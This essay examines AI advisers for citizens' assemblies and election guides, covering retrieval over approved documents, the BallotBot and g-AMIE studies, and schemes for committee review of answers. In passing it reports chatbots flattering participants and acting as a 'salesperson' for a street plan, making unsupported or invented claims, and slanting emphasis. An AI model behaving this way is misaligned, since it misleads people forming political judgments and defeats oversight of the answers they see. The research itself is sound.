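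Organisers could restore some common ground by letting each small group read all of its members' conversations. At BallotBot's rate of nine questions a person and 96 words an answer, a group of ten would receive 8,640 words of answers, which each member could read in 36 minutes. But some participants would ask fewer questions, or less naive ones, if they knew the others would read them.

It would also do little to help people who use the adviser in different languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that users cannot compare their answers with those given in a language they don't use.

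### What personalization is good for

A fixed 50-page briefing pack best suits people who read easily in one of the languages the organisers paid to translate it into. A participant who gets stuck on a technical term can ask an AI adviser to explain it more simply, and then ask again. Someone whose first language is Polish can read the answer in Polish. Changes like these can preserve the substance of an answer, although simplifying usually means leaving something out.

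Models do not yet reliably fit their explanations to the reader. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tested whether models' explanations for five levels of reader increased in length, jargon and amount of information at each level. GPT-5.1 achieved this for 3 percent of the topics and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14 percent, or 17 percent when it reasoned first. The explanations mostly got longer, but not consistently more technical. The simplest level was a college student, so the test provides little evidence about readers who left school at sixteen.

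The strongest argument for personalization is that people ask things no drafter would think of. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) told people about a planned street redesign and let them question chatbots about it. One participant asked whether the new trees were well-rooted, because urban trees often fail, and another asked whether anybody would collect the leaves. Both questions are sensible, but a document that answered every question like them would be too long to read.

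### What the Forum's participants concluded

Participants in Meta's 2023 forum debated whether chatbots should give everyone the same answers or tailor them to the user. The table shows the share who supported each of four proposals after deliberation, using results from Chang and colleagues.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise standardized responses that do not rely on user data | 61.2% | 57.0% | 57.2% | 64.6% |
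| Personalize with the user's online activity | 65.0% | 32.1% | 58.5% | 43.4% |
| Personalize with the user's online activity and permission | 83.2% | 58.4% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| Make information chatbots consistent and predictable | 75.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% | 75.8% |

Majorities in all four countries wanted standardized answers, and majorities also wanted personalized ones if the user agreed. At least 44 percent of participants in Brazil and 15 percent in Germany must have voted for both. The two preferences are compatible if answers are standardized by default and users can turn on personalization, which is roughly how Chang and colleagues read the votes. Support for standardized answers rose during the event in every country, by 4.5 to 10.2 percentage points.

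Final support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user was between 25 and 38 percent. Support was between 78 and 88 percent if users were told and could see and delete the history.

These votes are only indirect evidence about an adviser to a mini-public, because the proposals concerned chatbots in general and dealt mainly with the use of personal data. The last row of the table seems most relevant, but the alternative it offered was "unpredictable and edgy" responses, so a vote for consistency doesn't show support for giving everybody the same text. Permission solves less here than it does for privacy, because if Maria agrees to personalized answers, the other members of her group, who weren't asked, also lose some of the information they had in common with her.

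### Briefing first, questions second

One design is meant to combine a common text with individual answers. Everyone studies the same material before an AI adviser helps them question it. Hausladen and colleagues tested a version with 200 people, mostly in Britain, who played citizens of a fictional city voting on a street redesign. The plan, adapted from a real project in Lausanne, added trees, benches and bike lanes and removed parking.

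All participants received the same facts on six topics, half of them as text and pictures and half as a narrated 360-degree video. They then talked to two chatbots. "Flo" answered factual questions using a prepared set of facts, and "Gustavo" asked them what they thought and why. Finally, each participant voted.

When the researchers asked people what they remembered, those who had watched the video wrote 22 words on average, against 16 in the text group. In the video group, 54 percent of questions to Flo were about the six topics, compared with 45 percent in the text group, though this difference could be due to chance. Almost everyone used both chatbots, and about 60 percent found them moderately or very helpful.

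The experiment randomly varied only the format of the briefing, so it can show that video worked better than text for recall. Every participant had a briefing followed by a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether that combination works better than either alone.

Like the official consultation documents it imitated, the briefing gave neither the cost of the project nor the construction time. The researchers knew from trial runs that people asked about both, and put the answers in the chatbots' material. In the experiment, 15 percent of participants asked Flo about the construction time and 36 percent asked about the cost, so nearly two-thirds voted without having asked about the cost. Approval was 97 percent in the video group and 95 percent in the text group, but the researchers did not test whether it would have been lower if everyone had known the cost.

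Hausladen and colleagues suggest running such a trial before a real consultation to find out what the briefing lacks. If a third of the trial participants ask about cost, the common text should cover it. This works well for popular questions, and it would have given both Maria and David her price and his accident figures. It helps less with rarer questions. Three-quarters of the questions about the six topics were about something the briefing did not contain, and nobody could add all of those answers to it.

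Shared material can be unbalanced too. The briefing's facts came from the city's own planning documents, and it emphasised the design and its expected benefits. An opponent of the plan on an advisory committee would surely have asked, on first reading, for the cost to be included.

The common briefing also did not prevent sycophancy. Eight participants said, unprompted, that the chatbots flattered them or agreed too readily, and some called the AI a "salesperson" for the project. Gustavo's instructions, which required it always to reflect the participant's input, may explain part of this. Gustavo could not get four participants who were firmly hostile to the plan to consider another view.

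A common briefing should make it easier for a group to catch a wrong answer that one member received in private, but this experiment couldn't test that because the participants voted without discussing the plan with one another.

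## Does limiting the adviser to approved documents keep its answers within bounds?

A mini-public could limit its adviser to vetted material, much as the researchers in the street redesign experiment gave Flo a prepared set of facts. The committee would then read and correct the adviser's source documents, known as the corpus, instead of thousands of answers.

Most advisers of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages in the corpus that match the question and the model writes an answer from them. The value of the committee's approval depends on which passages the software selects and how the model uses them.

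### From the corpus to the answer

The University of Maryland's paper *VIOLETS* describes the steps in unusual detail. VIOLETS is a chatbot about voting procedures that the university planned to test with residents of Montgomery County, Maryland, during the November 2026 midterm elections.

The team first copies the web pages of the state and county election boards, keeps what is relevant to the 2026 elections, and splits it into segments of about 512 tokens, or a little under 400 words. The boards approved the wording when they published the pages, but they have not approved where the software splits it. If a page gives a rule in one paragraph and the exception in the next, a cut between them leaves a segment with only the rule. In a briefing document, a cut could separate an argument from the reply that an opponent on the committee had insisted on.

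The software then has to match segments to questions. A second, smaller model converts each segment into a long list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It converts the participant's question in the same way, and the software compares the two lists by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the list for the question and p the list for a passage. The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results, and |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With lists of only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) has a similarity of 24 / 25 = 0.96 to a passage at (4, 3), but only 15 / 25 = 0.6 to a passage at (5, 0). The score reflects shared subject matter and vocabulary. The formula does not measure whether a passage is important or which side it supports. The committee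 has not approved this ranking and could not do so by reading the documents, because the ranking is different for every question.

For each answer, VIOLETS passes the seven best segments of the corpus to the model. The rest of the corpus has no effect on that answer, however carefully anyone corrected it. The model also receives the conversation so far and a set of standing instructions. A committee could vet these instructions in an evening, and probably should, because a line such as "mention the main objection in every answer" would affect more answers than any single passage.

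The model then writes its answer, which nobody has approved. The retrieved passages make some words much more likely, but the model still uses what it learned in training, even when instructed to rely only on the passages. Sometimes the request goes beyond the documents. In CBS Colorado's *AI prompt aims to help voters understand Colorado's lengthy 2026 ballot* (2026), a lobbyist advises voters to copy the exact wording of a ballot measure into a chatbot and ask for a plain-English version with pros and cons. The wording of a measure doesn't normally include the case against it. Unless voters also paste in the arguments from the official guide, the chatbot has to get them from somewhere else.

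Finally, the adviser cites its sources. VIOLETS has a filter that removes any web address not on a list of official ones. This guarantees that a link leads to an official page, but the filter does not check whether that page supports the sentence next to the link. VIOLETS also sends a question to a human reviewer when the retrieved segments do not contain enough to answer it.

### How a balanced corpus can produce a one-sided answer

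Suppose a citizens' assembly is considering rent control. The committee has approved a corpus of twenty passages, ten for and ten against, and the software passes the best four to the model. A participant asks, "Will rent control stop landlords from pricing out tenants?" Supporters of rent control talk about tenants and being priced out, while opponents talk more about investment and supply. The top of the ranking might look like this, with invented similarity scores:

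| Rank | Passage | Side | Similarity | Passed to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sudden rent rises force tenants to move | For | 0.82 | Yes |
| 2 | Landlords charge more where homes are scarce | For | 0.80 | Yes |
| 3 | High rents price pensioners out of their districts | For | 0.78 | Yes |
| 4 | Landlords may sell flats instead of letting them | Against | 0.75 | Yes |
| 5 | Developers build fewer homes | Against | 0.74 | No |
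| 6 | Owners spend less on repairs | Against | 0.71 | No |

The model receives three passages for rent control and one against. It can write an accurate answer from them, with a correct citation after every sentence, but most of the answer will probably favour rent control. The point about developers, which many opponents would put first, scored 0.01 too low to be included. Another participant who asks whether rent control will "discourage investment in housing" might get three passages against and one for. Neither answer would reflect the ten-to-ten balance of the corpus the committee approved.

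Even a ranking that ignored the wording of the question would often be uneven. There are 4,845 ways to draw four passages from twenty:

- Two for and two against: 45 × 45 = 2,025 ways, or 42 percent
- Three on one side and one on the other: 2 × 120 × 10 = 2,400 ways, or 50 percent
- All four on the same side: 2 × 210 = 420 ways, or 9 percent

So random draws would give an even split less than half the time. Random imbalances would tend to cancel out over a long conversation, but imbalances that come from vocabulary tend to persist, because a person who talks about landlords and tenants in the first question will probably do so in the fifth.

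Organisers could label every passage as for, against or neutral, and have the software retrieve two from each side. The committee could approve the labels. This would help with questions like the one above but work badly for narrow ones. If someone asks which buildings the proposal covers, the two best passages "against" may be irrelevant.

For a short corpus, it seems better to leave out the retrieval step. A 50-page pack is about 25,000 words, which many current models can take in with every question. The model would then always have both lists of arguments available, as a reader of the document does. It would still have to select what to mention, because a 96-word answer can't include much of a 50-page pack.

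### What the BallotBot experiment measured

BallotBot is the best test so far of whether people learn more from a chatbot than from the document it draws on. In October 2024, Ash and colleagues randomly assigned 1,463 California voters to one of three ballot measures and gave each voter either the official voter guide's text on that measure or a chatbot that drew on the same text. Everyone then took a quiz with the document or chatbot still open.

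The corpus came close to what a mini-public's committee would produce. California's Secretary of State compiles the guide, which includes an impartial analysis of each measure and a summary by the Attorney General. Supporters and opponents write their own arguments and rebut each other's, but unlike members of an advisory committee, they cannot correct the other side's text.

| Outcome | With the voter guide | Difference with BallotBot |
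|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82.1% | 0.9 points lower (not significant) |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 75.7% | 13.7 points higher |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 5.5 seconds longer |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 6.9 seconds shorter |
| Quiz a week later, with neither source | 66.2% | 0.3 points lower (not significant) |

The answers to the basic questions were on the first page or two of the guide's text, while the in-depth questions required more reading. BallotBot therefore helped with the questions that people would otherwise have had to search the guide to answer. That help is useful in itself, but a week later neither group knew more than the other.

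Ash and colleagues also conclude that BallotBot made people less overconfident on the in-depth questions. The share of answers that participants felt sure of but got wrong fell by 13.6 points. But the share of all answers that were wrong fell by 13.7 points, so people may just have had fewer wrong answers to feel sure about.

The estimates are too imprecise to show whether BallotBot changed how people voted. Among the voters who reported how they had voted, support was 1 point higher in the BallotBot group for the minimum wage measure, 8.6 points higher for rent control and 9 points higher for tougher criminal penalties. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the margin of error on the last one is about 12 points either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 3 points to a rise of about 21.

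The most important gap for a committee is that Ash and colleagues report no check of BallotBot's answers against the guide. The quiz is only indirect evidence of the chatbot's accuracy. People who used it got 89.4 percent of the in-depth questions right, so most of what it told them about those questions must have been right. The other 10.6 percent could be the chatbot's mistakes or the users' own. The 2025 preprint *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* reports that a retrieval-based chatbot about parties also raised its users' knowledge, which is likewise only indirect evidence that its answers were accurate.

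The quiz was also an easy test for an adviser limited to approved documents. The researchers wrote every question from the guide, so the documents always contained the answer. About 35 percent of the messages people sent to BallotBot were quiz questions they had pasted in. Members of a citizens' assembly ask their own questions, in their own words, often about things the documents don't cover.

The quiz also did not test for balance. One question asked how the minimum wage would affect smaller businesses and local communities "according to Proposition 32". The supporters' argument that it would benefit local economies was marked correct, while the opponents' argument that it would hurt smaller businesses was marked wrong. A chatbot that gave only the supporters' case would have helped people get this question right.

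It isn't clear how strictly the guide limited BallotBot. When Ash and colleagues registered the experiment, they described a chatbot that "exclusively provides official information from the voter guide". They repeat that claim in one place in the paper but elsewhere describe the guide as supplementing the model's general knowledge. If the model may add what it learned in training, the committee has approved only part of the material behind the answers.

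The appendix contains one conversation, about the minimum wage measure. The voter's third question was whether lawmakers had considered the job losses, and BallotBot replied that lawmakers and analysts had. In support, it gave the opponents' arguments and an estimate by the state's Legislative Analyst, but nothing about what any lawmaker had considered. One example can't give an error rate, but the question is an ordinary one, and the unsupported claim is easy to miss because the sentences around it are well supported.

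BallotBot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, and newer models would probably keep closer to the guide. But organisations with limited budgets do not always use the newest model. The University of Maryland, for example, chose GPT-4o-mini for VIOLETS in 2026.

### Who approved the other systems' sources?

A team at Stanford built a similar guide for the 2024 elections with data from Ballotpedia, a non-profit encyclopedia of American politics. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used the guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with people who used whatever source they preferred, guide users reported a stronger intention to vote, less hostility towards the other party, and a closer match between their policy preferences and the candidates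 they chose.

These are users' ratings, so they have the same weakness as participants' ratings of a briefing document. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy and affects voting intentions* (2026) rightly refers to perceived trustworthiness in its title and stresses the need for independent evaluation. The comparison also differs from BallotBot's because the other group didn't read Ballotpedia's own pages, so the experiment can't show what changed when a model rewrote them.

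Ballotpedia (2026) says that its professional editorial staff research, write and verify its content, which it calls "neutral by design". Editing by one organisation is a weaker protection against slant than correction by opponents. It may well be enough for a list of candidates and dates, but a mini-public would want people from both campaigns to read the arguments about a ballot measure.

Ballotpedia's data also supply VoteMate, an assistant that answers questions about a voter's own ballot. When VoteMate (2026) announced the partnership, its chief executive, Alex Iovine, said, "An AI solution is only as trustworthy as the data that powers it." The data limit how trustworthy the answers can be, but the answers can still be less trustworthy than the data. The Stanford team plans to compare VoteMate with leading general models on accuracy and neutrality, which would be much more informative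 than users' ratings. But Iovine is on the project team, so the comparison won't be fully independent.

An adviser at the University of Wuppertal is more relevant here because its users were members of a mini-public. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes this mini-public as the first in Germany to offer participants an AI system designed for the purpose. The participants considered how a mid-sized town in North Rhine-Westphalia could encourage democratic participation. The organisers filled the chatbot's database with the information that experts had given the participants, who could then ask the chatbot questions at any time.

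The experts supplied the corpus, and Blank mentions no committee of opposing sides that approved it. The design still has an advantage over an encyclopedia, because participants had received the same information from the experts and so had some chance of noticing a wrong answer. The researchers observed the whole process, surveyed participants three times and interviewed some of them. They set out to learn how participants reacted, how the chatbot affected the deliberation and whether it added anything. Their questions did not include whether the chatbot's answers matched what the experts had said, although that would be fairly easy to check in such a small corpus.

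Make.org, a French civic technology organisation, built Panoramic for the general public. The tool answers questions about the Citizens' Convention on the End of Life, in which 185 randomly selected people discussed assisted dying. David Mas of Make.org told Democracy Technologies that the software finds some 30 to 50 passages from the debates and the model summarises them. This should reduce the problem of a three-to-one split, since a wider selection is less likely to leave out an entire line of argument. Mas said, without giving error rates, that the tool had passed intensive testing and did not hallucinate if people asked honest questions, though it sometimes missed things.

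Make.org built Panoramic's corpus from what was available, which was the videos of the plenary sessions and the final report. Nobody selected the material for balance. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who sat on the convention's governance committee, complained in the same interview that the tool mostly repeated the experts, because they were the ones on film. As far as she knew, nobody had recorded the citizens' small-group discussions. Even if every passage in the corpus is authentic and every answer is faithful to it, a user could still conclude that the convention consisted mainly of experts talking.

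Mas also called it empowering that "nobody edits the answers for you." That may be true for someone who distrusts official summaries, but an editor who had attended the convention could have added that the citizens had their own views.

### How often do answers go beyond their sources?

In the best-known test, Magesh and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024) put more than 200 questions to commercial legal research tools, which retrieve court decisions and other legal texts before they answer. Depending on the tool, between 17 and 33 percent of the answers were false or cited a source that did not support them. The tools did better than GPT-4 without retrieval but were far less reliable than their providers had advertised. An adviser with a 50-page briefing document should do better, because legal databases are enormous and deciding which case applies takes judgment, but it would be rash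 to assume that it makes no such errors.

Tests from the 2026 American elections provide newer figures, but they covered general chatbots with access to the open web. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on an ongoing study of seven products by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 5.1 percent of all answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9 percent contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. For questions about how to vote, 13.9 percent of answers were outdated or wrong. A study by the start-up Forum AI, which Arab News also covered, found at least one factual error in almost 40 percent of answers. The two studies tested similar products, so they probably asked different questions or counted errors differently. Neither figure can be used as the error rate of an adviser with a fixed corpus.

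In the NPR report, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about one in three answers about voting, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used an interface for programmers, but the researchers found similar results through the ordinary website. The products also search the web differently, so the models may not explain the whole gap. Still, a committee approving a corpus probably also needs to consider which model will write the answers.

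Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots had written for addresses in every American county. Some of the chatbots had access to trusted data as well as the web, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships that supplied reliable election information. ChatGPT nevertheless listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites whose content was apparently written with AI. This is evidence that adding an approved source does not prevent errors when an adviser can also use other sources. It is weaker evidence about an adviser that has only the approved source.

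A company can also stop using a source. Princeton researchers tested ChatGPT through volunteers' own accounts before the November 2026 election and again about a week after it. OpenAI had built official voting information from Democracy Works, a non-profit, into ChatGPT. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that 78 percent of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works before the vote, and none did afterward. ChatGPT also named a candidate as the better match in 2 of 576 answers before the vote and 34 of 616 after it.

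The results are preliminary, but they show that the sources behind a commercial adviser's answers can change completely within weeks. Organisers who want the committee's approval to remain meaningful need to control the corpus themselves. The results don't show that the approved source had kept ChatGPT from giving advice, because the researchers had changed the question from whom to vote for to whom the person should have voted for, and OpenAI may have relaxed other election safeguards at the same time.

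### Errors that a citation check would miss

An answer can mislead by leaving something out, even if organisers have checked every sentence against the passage it cites and found it supported. CyberScoop describes chatbot answers that name the Republican and the Democrat in a race but not the third-party candidates, so voters think only two people are running. The names given are correct, and any citations probably would be too. To notice the omission, a checker has to know the full list of candidates, which means comparing the answer with the whole corpus, not just the passages it cites.

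Emphasis is harder to judge because the right emphasis isn't always clear. When a reporter for Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) asked Claude about a California campaign finance measure, Claude provided plenty of useful information and then summed the measure up as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was really about the influence of big money in politics. Either summary would pass a citation check, though each sounds like something one side would say. A committee with members from both sides would argue about the sentence and might settle on a version with both points.

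In a subtler case, from the printed BallotBot conversation, a voter asked about the controversies over the minimum wage measure. The chatbot gave two arguments in favour and three against, and raised job losses three times, though it added that the overall effect on jobs would probably be minimal. Only in the next answer, after the voter asked specifically about job losses, did it mention the Legislative Analyst's view that the number of jobs might rise or fall, by less than a quarter of one percent either way. A voter who stopped after two questions would have had a gloomier impression than the guide's own analysis supports.

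An adviser that could only show exact quotations from the approved documents would avoid errors of wording, but it would still have to choose which ones to show.

The approved documents don't answer every question. BallotBot told users that the information was "not available in the retrieved data" in 746 of 6,805 exchanges, or 11 percent. Since the guide contained the answers to all the quiz questions, most of these replies were probably to questions people wrote themselves. If all of them were, BallotBot gave this reply to about 17 percent of the messages that weren't pasted from the quiz.

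A refusal like this is better than an invented answer. But the message refers to the retrieved data, which is only part of the guide, and the answer may be in a passage that the software ranked too low. Users can't tell whether the guide doesn't cover their question or the search failed, and they might draw the wrong conclusion in either case. Someone who asks whether a measure will raise taxes and gets no answer may assume that it won't.

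A fixed corpus also limits people who read it directly. Before the quiz, Ash and colleagues asked voters to write down questions that mattered to their own decision, and later invited them to look for the answers. About 73 percent of those with the guide said they found one. The share was practically the same for those with BallotBot, although they spent 80 percent longer looking. The chatbot made asking more attractive, but it couldn't supply information that the guide didn't contain.

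An adviser that answers only from approved documents can favour one side if those documents cover that side's concerns more thoroughly. If limited to the street redesign briefing, it would have answered questions about trees and benches in full, but had nothing to say to people worried about the price. An adviser allowed to use general knowledge would have given those people some answer, but from material that no committee had seen. Neither option is satisfactory, and organisers have to choose one when they write the adviser's instructions.

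An assembly that meets over several weekends has a partial remedy. The organisers can collect the questions the adviser declined to answer and give them to the advisory committee, which can first check whether the corpus already contains an answer that the search missed. If it doesn't, the organisers can draft a new passage, the two sides can correct it, and the adviser can use it from the next session on. The person who asked would wait a few weeks for an answer, but it would rest on text that both sides had read.

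## Can each answer be approved before the participant sees it?

Organisers who find approved sources too weak a safeguard can show participants only answers, or at least only sentences, that a committee has cleared. In *Creating ethical conversational agents for voting advice applications*, Liebrecht and Kamoen (2026) compare AI methods by how much control they give the sender of the information and how much they give the user, and associate more sender control with more correct information. Organisers can take that control by writing every reply in advance, limiting the model to quoting cleared text, having a person approve each answer before it is sent, or answering all participants' questions together.

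### Replies written in advance

A scripted chatbot only matches each question to a reply that people wrote beforehand. In *I Need a CAVAA*, Kamoen and Liebrecht (2022) tested one inside a voting advice application. Its users scored higher on political knowledge than people who used the plain questionnaire, but the two versions had different layouts and no election was near. Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout (2026) fixed both problems in *In Pursuit of Informed Voters*, which reports new experiments run before the Dutch parliamentary election of 2023. Chatbot users again felt better informed, but this time they did no better on a factual test.

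The new chatbot offered three buttons beside each of 30 political statements. One explained a key term, one described the current situation, and one listed up to three arguments on each side. The two lists were always the same length, because a longer list might sway the reader. Users could also type a question. The software then tried to identify the type of question, such as a request for a party's position, and displayed the reply the researchers had written for it. The whole research team cross-checked the replies, and a committee of opponents could have read and corrected them in the same way.

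Matching typed questions to replies worked badly. In the first experiment, 46 students typed 54 questions, and the chatbot answered 48.1 percent of them correctly. Before the European election of 2024, 78 people from a wider public typed 40 questions, and the share answered correctly fell to 27.5 percent. These percentages don't distinguish between admissions that the chatbot had not understood and approved replies to a different question. An admission does little harm, but a mismatched reply can mislead even though the sender has approved every word and every word is true. A participant who asks who would pay for a plan and receives the vetted paragraph on its benefits may take that paragraph as the answer.

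A current language model would probably match questions to replies much better than this software, which had to sort questions into a short list of types. The model could return only the number of a reply, which would leave the committee's wording unchanged.

Few users typed anything. The students clicked a button for 45 percent of the statements but typed a question for only 3 percent. *I Need a CAVAA* had already found that a structured design gave the best experience because it did the most to encourage questions. The typed questions were still useful to the designers. The largest group, 16 of the 54, was about party positions, which had no button. The 2024 version added one.

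The 2024 experiment also compared the chatbot with an ordinary web page that held the same information behind clickable links. Users rated the two about equally. On the page, they opened the arguments for and against 18 to 22 percent of the statements, depending on their education and political interest, compared with 6 to 12 percent in the chatbot. Part of this gap may come from rereading, because users had to click again to reread an argument on the page but not in the chat. Even so, if people have written all the replies, a chat window may add little to a well-organised document.

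### Quotation without rewording

An adviser can respond to more questions if the model may choose passages from an approved document but may not reword them. In the safest design, the software numbers the passages, the model returns only numbers, such as 4 and 17, and the software copies those passages from the committee's file. If the model typed out the quotations itself, it could change a word, though a program could catch this by comparing each quotation with the original letter by letter.

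The committee would then have read every sentence a participant could see, but it wouldn't know which ones would appear together. With ten passages on each side, as in the rent control example, there are 4,845 possible sets of four, many of them lopsided.

The committee could reduce that number by approving each argument paired with the other side's reply, and by having the software show only whole pairs. Ten pairs, shown two at a time, make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 combinations. Each combination would contain two passages from each side, or 240 words if each passage has 60, and a committee member could read all 45 combinations in 45 minutes.

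Some pairs would be less fair than others. A strong argument could be paired with a weak reply, and a model that often chose that pair would help one side. Committee members would notice such pairs if they read all 45 combinations, but they would not know how often participants would see each one. They would also have to write passages that make sense alone, because a passage that begins "This would also reduce investment" is unclear without the sentence before it.

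Participants would lose most of the help that made the adviser attractive. The adviser could not simplify a passage, translate it or apply it to somebody's circumstances. If Maria asked whether her supplier's van could still stop outside her shop for ten minutes, she would get the approved sentence about deliveries and have to work out for herself whether it covered the van. If she didn't understand the sentence, the adviser could only show her another approved one.

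### A reviewer for every answer

The model can write freely if a person approves each draft before the participant sees it. Medicine has a well-developed example of this, because the law usually makes a licensed professional responsible for advice to a patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system called g-AMIE, in which a doctor must approve any diagnosis or treatment plan.

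g-AMIE first interviews the patient by text, but it may not give advice about the patient's own case. A second program, built on the same language model, checks each message for such advice before it goes out and rewrites it if necessary. When g-AMIE has enough information, it drafts a case note and a message to the patient. A doctor reads both beside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient doesn't have to be online during the review, so the doctor can do it later.

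Trained actors tested the design by playing patients in 60 invented cases. They played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same ban on advice. The supervising doctors did not know who or what had conducted the interview. They approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3 percent of the cases. Their reviews took about 40 percent less time than doctors had needed for full text consultations in an earlier study. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were wordier. Doctors said in interviews that the editing was mentally demanding.

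The benefit of the review is less clear. Independent doctors compared the diagnoses before and after editing, and judged that the edits had improved them in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. They also thought the supervisor had failed to edit the message appropriately in 26 cases. But Vedadi and colleagues found that supervisors consistently corrected details that the system had made up. The supervisors had no special training for the task, and they and the independent doctors may have imagined different clinical settings, which would account for some of the disagreement. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, though these particular results don't make the design look good.

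If the pattern holds elsewhere, reviewers are better at catching invented facts than at improving judgments. That is a problem for a mini-public, because whether an answer is slanted is a matter of judgment.

Review is also slow compared with conversation. At Alan Health, an online medical service, a doctor must rate every reply from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. If participants in a mini-public had to wait that long for each reply, nine questions could take two and a quarter hours.

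Even at that speed, reviewing the answers would require a large staff. Suppose 100 participants each ask nine questions during a two-hour session, and a reviewer needs 24 seconds to read an answer and two minutes to check it. The 900 answers would take 36 hours to review, so 18 people would have to work the whole session without a break. They would need longer if they joined different conversations at random points and wanted to see what each participant had already read. Rereading a nine-answer conversation from the start to check each new answer means reading 45 answers instead of nine.

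### When the reviewers come from opposing sides

A single doctor can release g-AMIE's message because doctors share the same training and each invented case had a correct diagnosis. There is no such standard for an answer about whether rent control helps tenants. A single reviewer would bring only their own political views, so organisers would need at least two reviewers for each answer, one from each side. The session described above would then need 36 reviewers.

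Reviewers from opposing sides would also release fewer answers immediately. If each side objected to one answer in five, and never to the same one, only 60 percent would pass without changes. That would rise to 80 percent if both sides always objected to the same answers, but the lower figure seems more realistic because opponents tend to dislike different sentences. The reviewers would have to discuss any answer that drew an objection while a participant waited.

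An advisory committee can spend a week arguing about a paragraph of the briefing document, which may well improve it, but reviewers in a live session don't have that time. A reviewer could block an answer just by delaying it until the participant has voted. Organisers could set a time limit, after which the answer goes out with both sides' objections attached. That would be fairer than letting one side block it, and participants might learn from the objections, but the reviewers would not have approved the answer.

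The arrangement would also let campaigners read individual participants' questions as they came in. A reviewer who saw that someone was wavering would have a motive to word the next correction to sway that person. Removing names would help, though in a group of a hundred people some questions would still identify the person who asked.

Google's way of dividing the conversation would also be hard to copy. Its system can speak freely as long as it gives no individual advice, but it isn't always clear what counts as advice. When three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations as advice or not, they agreed on about 80 percent. A mini-public would have to make a harder distinction, between harmless remarks and remarks that could favour a side, because almost any fact about a disputed policy could favour one.

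### One answer for everyone who asked

The interview stage of g-AMIE may be more useful to a mini-public than the release stage. In the Google test, the system asked about 64 percent of the warning signs that the examiners wanted covered, while neither human group asked about more than 52 percent. A chatbot that could do this could help participants work out what they want to know and leave the answering to people. If Maria typed "What about deliveries?", it could ask whether she meant access for vans, the cost of delays or the two years of building work, and then pass on a clear question.

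Organisers could then pool the questions. Software would group similar questions, someone would draft one answer for each set, and the advisory committee would correct it. Everyone would receive every answer, as in an expert plenary, but in writing and after both sides had time to object.

Vedadi and colleagues mention a similar arrangement in India. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers over WhatsApp. When it cannot answer one, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on a consensus answer, and over time this improves the chatbot's source material. Nurse-midwives share a profession, but a political committee has opposing sides, and a simple majority could let the larger side outvote the smaller one. A mini-public would need a rule that members from both sides must accept each answer.

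Pooling restores all five conditions of vetting, because the answers form a finished text that is the same for everyone. If 900 questions fell into 60 groups and the committee spent 15 minutes on each group, it would need 15 hours, which is too much for one night but possible between two weekends of an assembly. Participants could read all 60 answers, at 96 words each, in 24 minutes.

Participants could not hold a conversation with the adviser, because anyone who wanted to follow up on an answer would have to wait for the next round. A chain of three questions could last as long as the assembly. Grouping the questions also gives somebody influence over the agenda. Software would treat "Will rents fall?" and "Will my rent fall?" as similar, but the second may come from a tenant whose building the proposal exempts. Committee members should therefore see the original questions as well as the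 summary of each group.

### How far 200 approved answers would go

The cost of all these restrictions depends on how many questions the approved material covers. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that participants ask 6,600 questions, about as many as BallotBot's users did, and that 200 approved answers cover 80 percent of them:

- 6,600 × 0.80 = 5,280 questions with an approved answer
- 6,600 − 5,280 = 1,320 questions without one

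At 96 words each, a committee member could read all 200 answers in 80 minutes, but the organisers would still have to deal with the other 1,320.

| Treatment of the 1,320 questions | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Refuse them | If each person asks nine questions and the gaps fall at random, 87 percent of participants meet at least one refusal |
| Delay them for individual review | Each reviewer spends about 53 hours reading and checking |
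| Let the model answer freely | Participants read about 127,000 words that no committee has seen |

Because of these gaps, a participant with an unusual job or disability might meet several refusals, while participants with common concerns might never meet one. Each additional answer would help less, because the committee would presumably cover the most common questions first. If every further 200 answers halved the number of unanswered questions, the committee would have to write 600 more to reduce it to 330.

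The example also assumes that the program always chooses the right reply. If it chose the wrong one for one in ten of the covered questions, 528 questions would get an approved answer to a different question.

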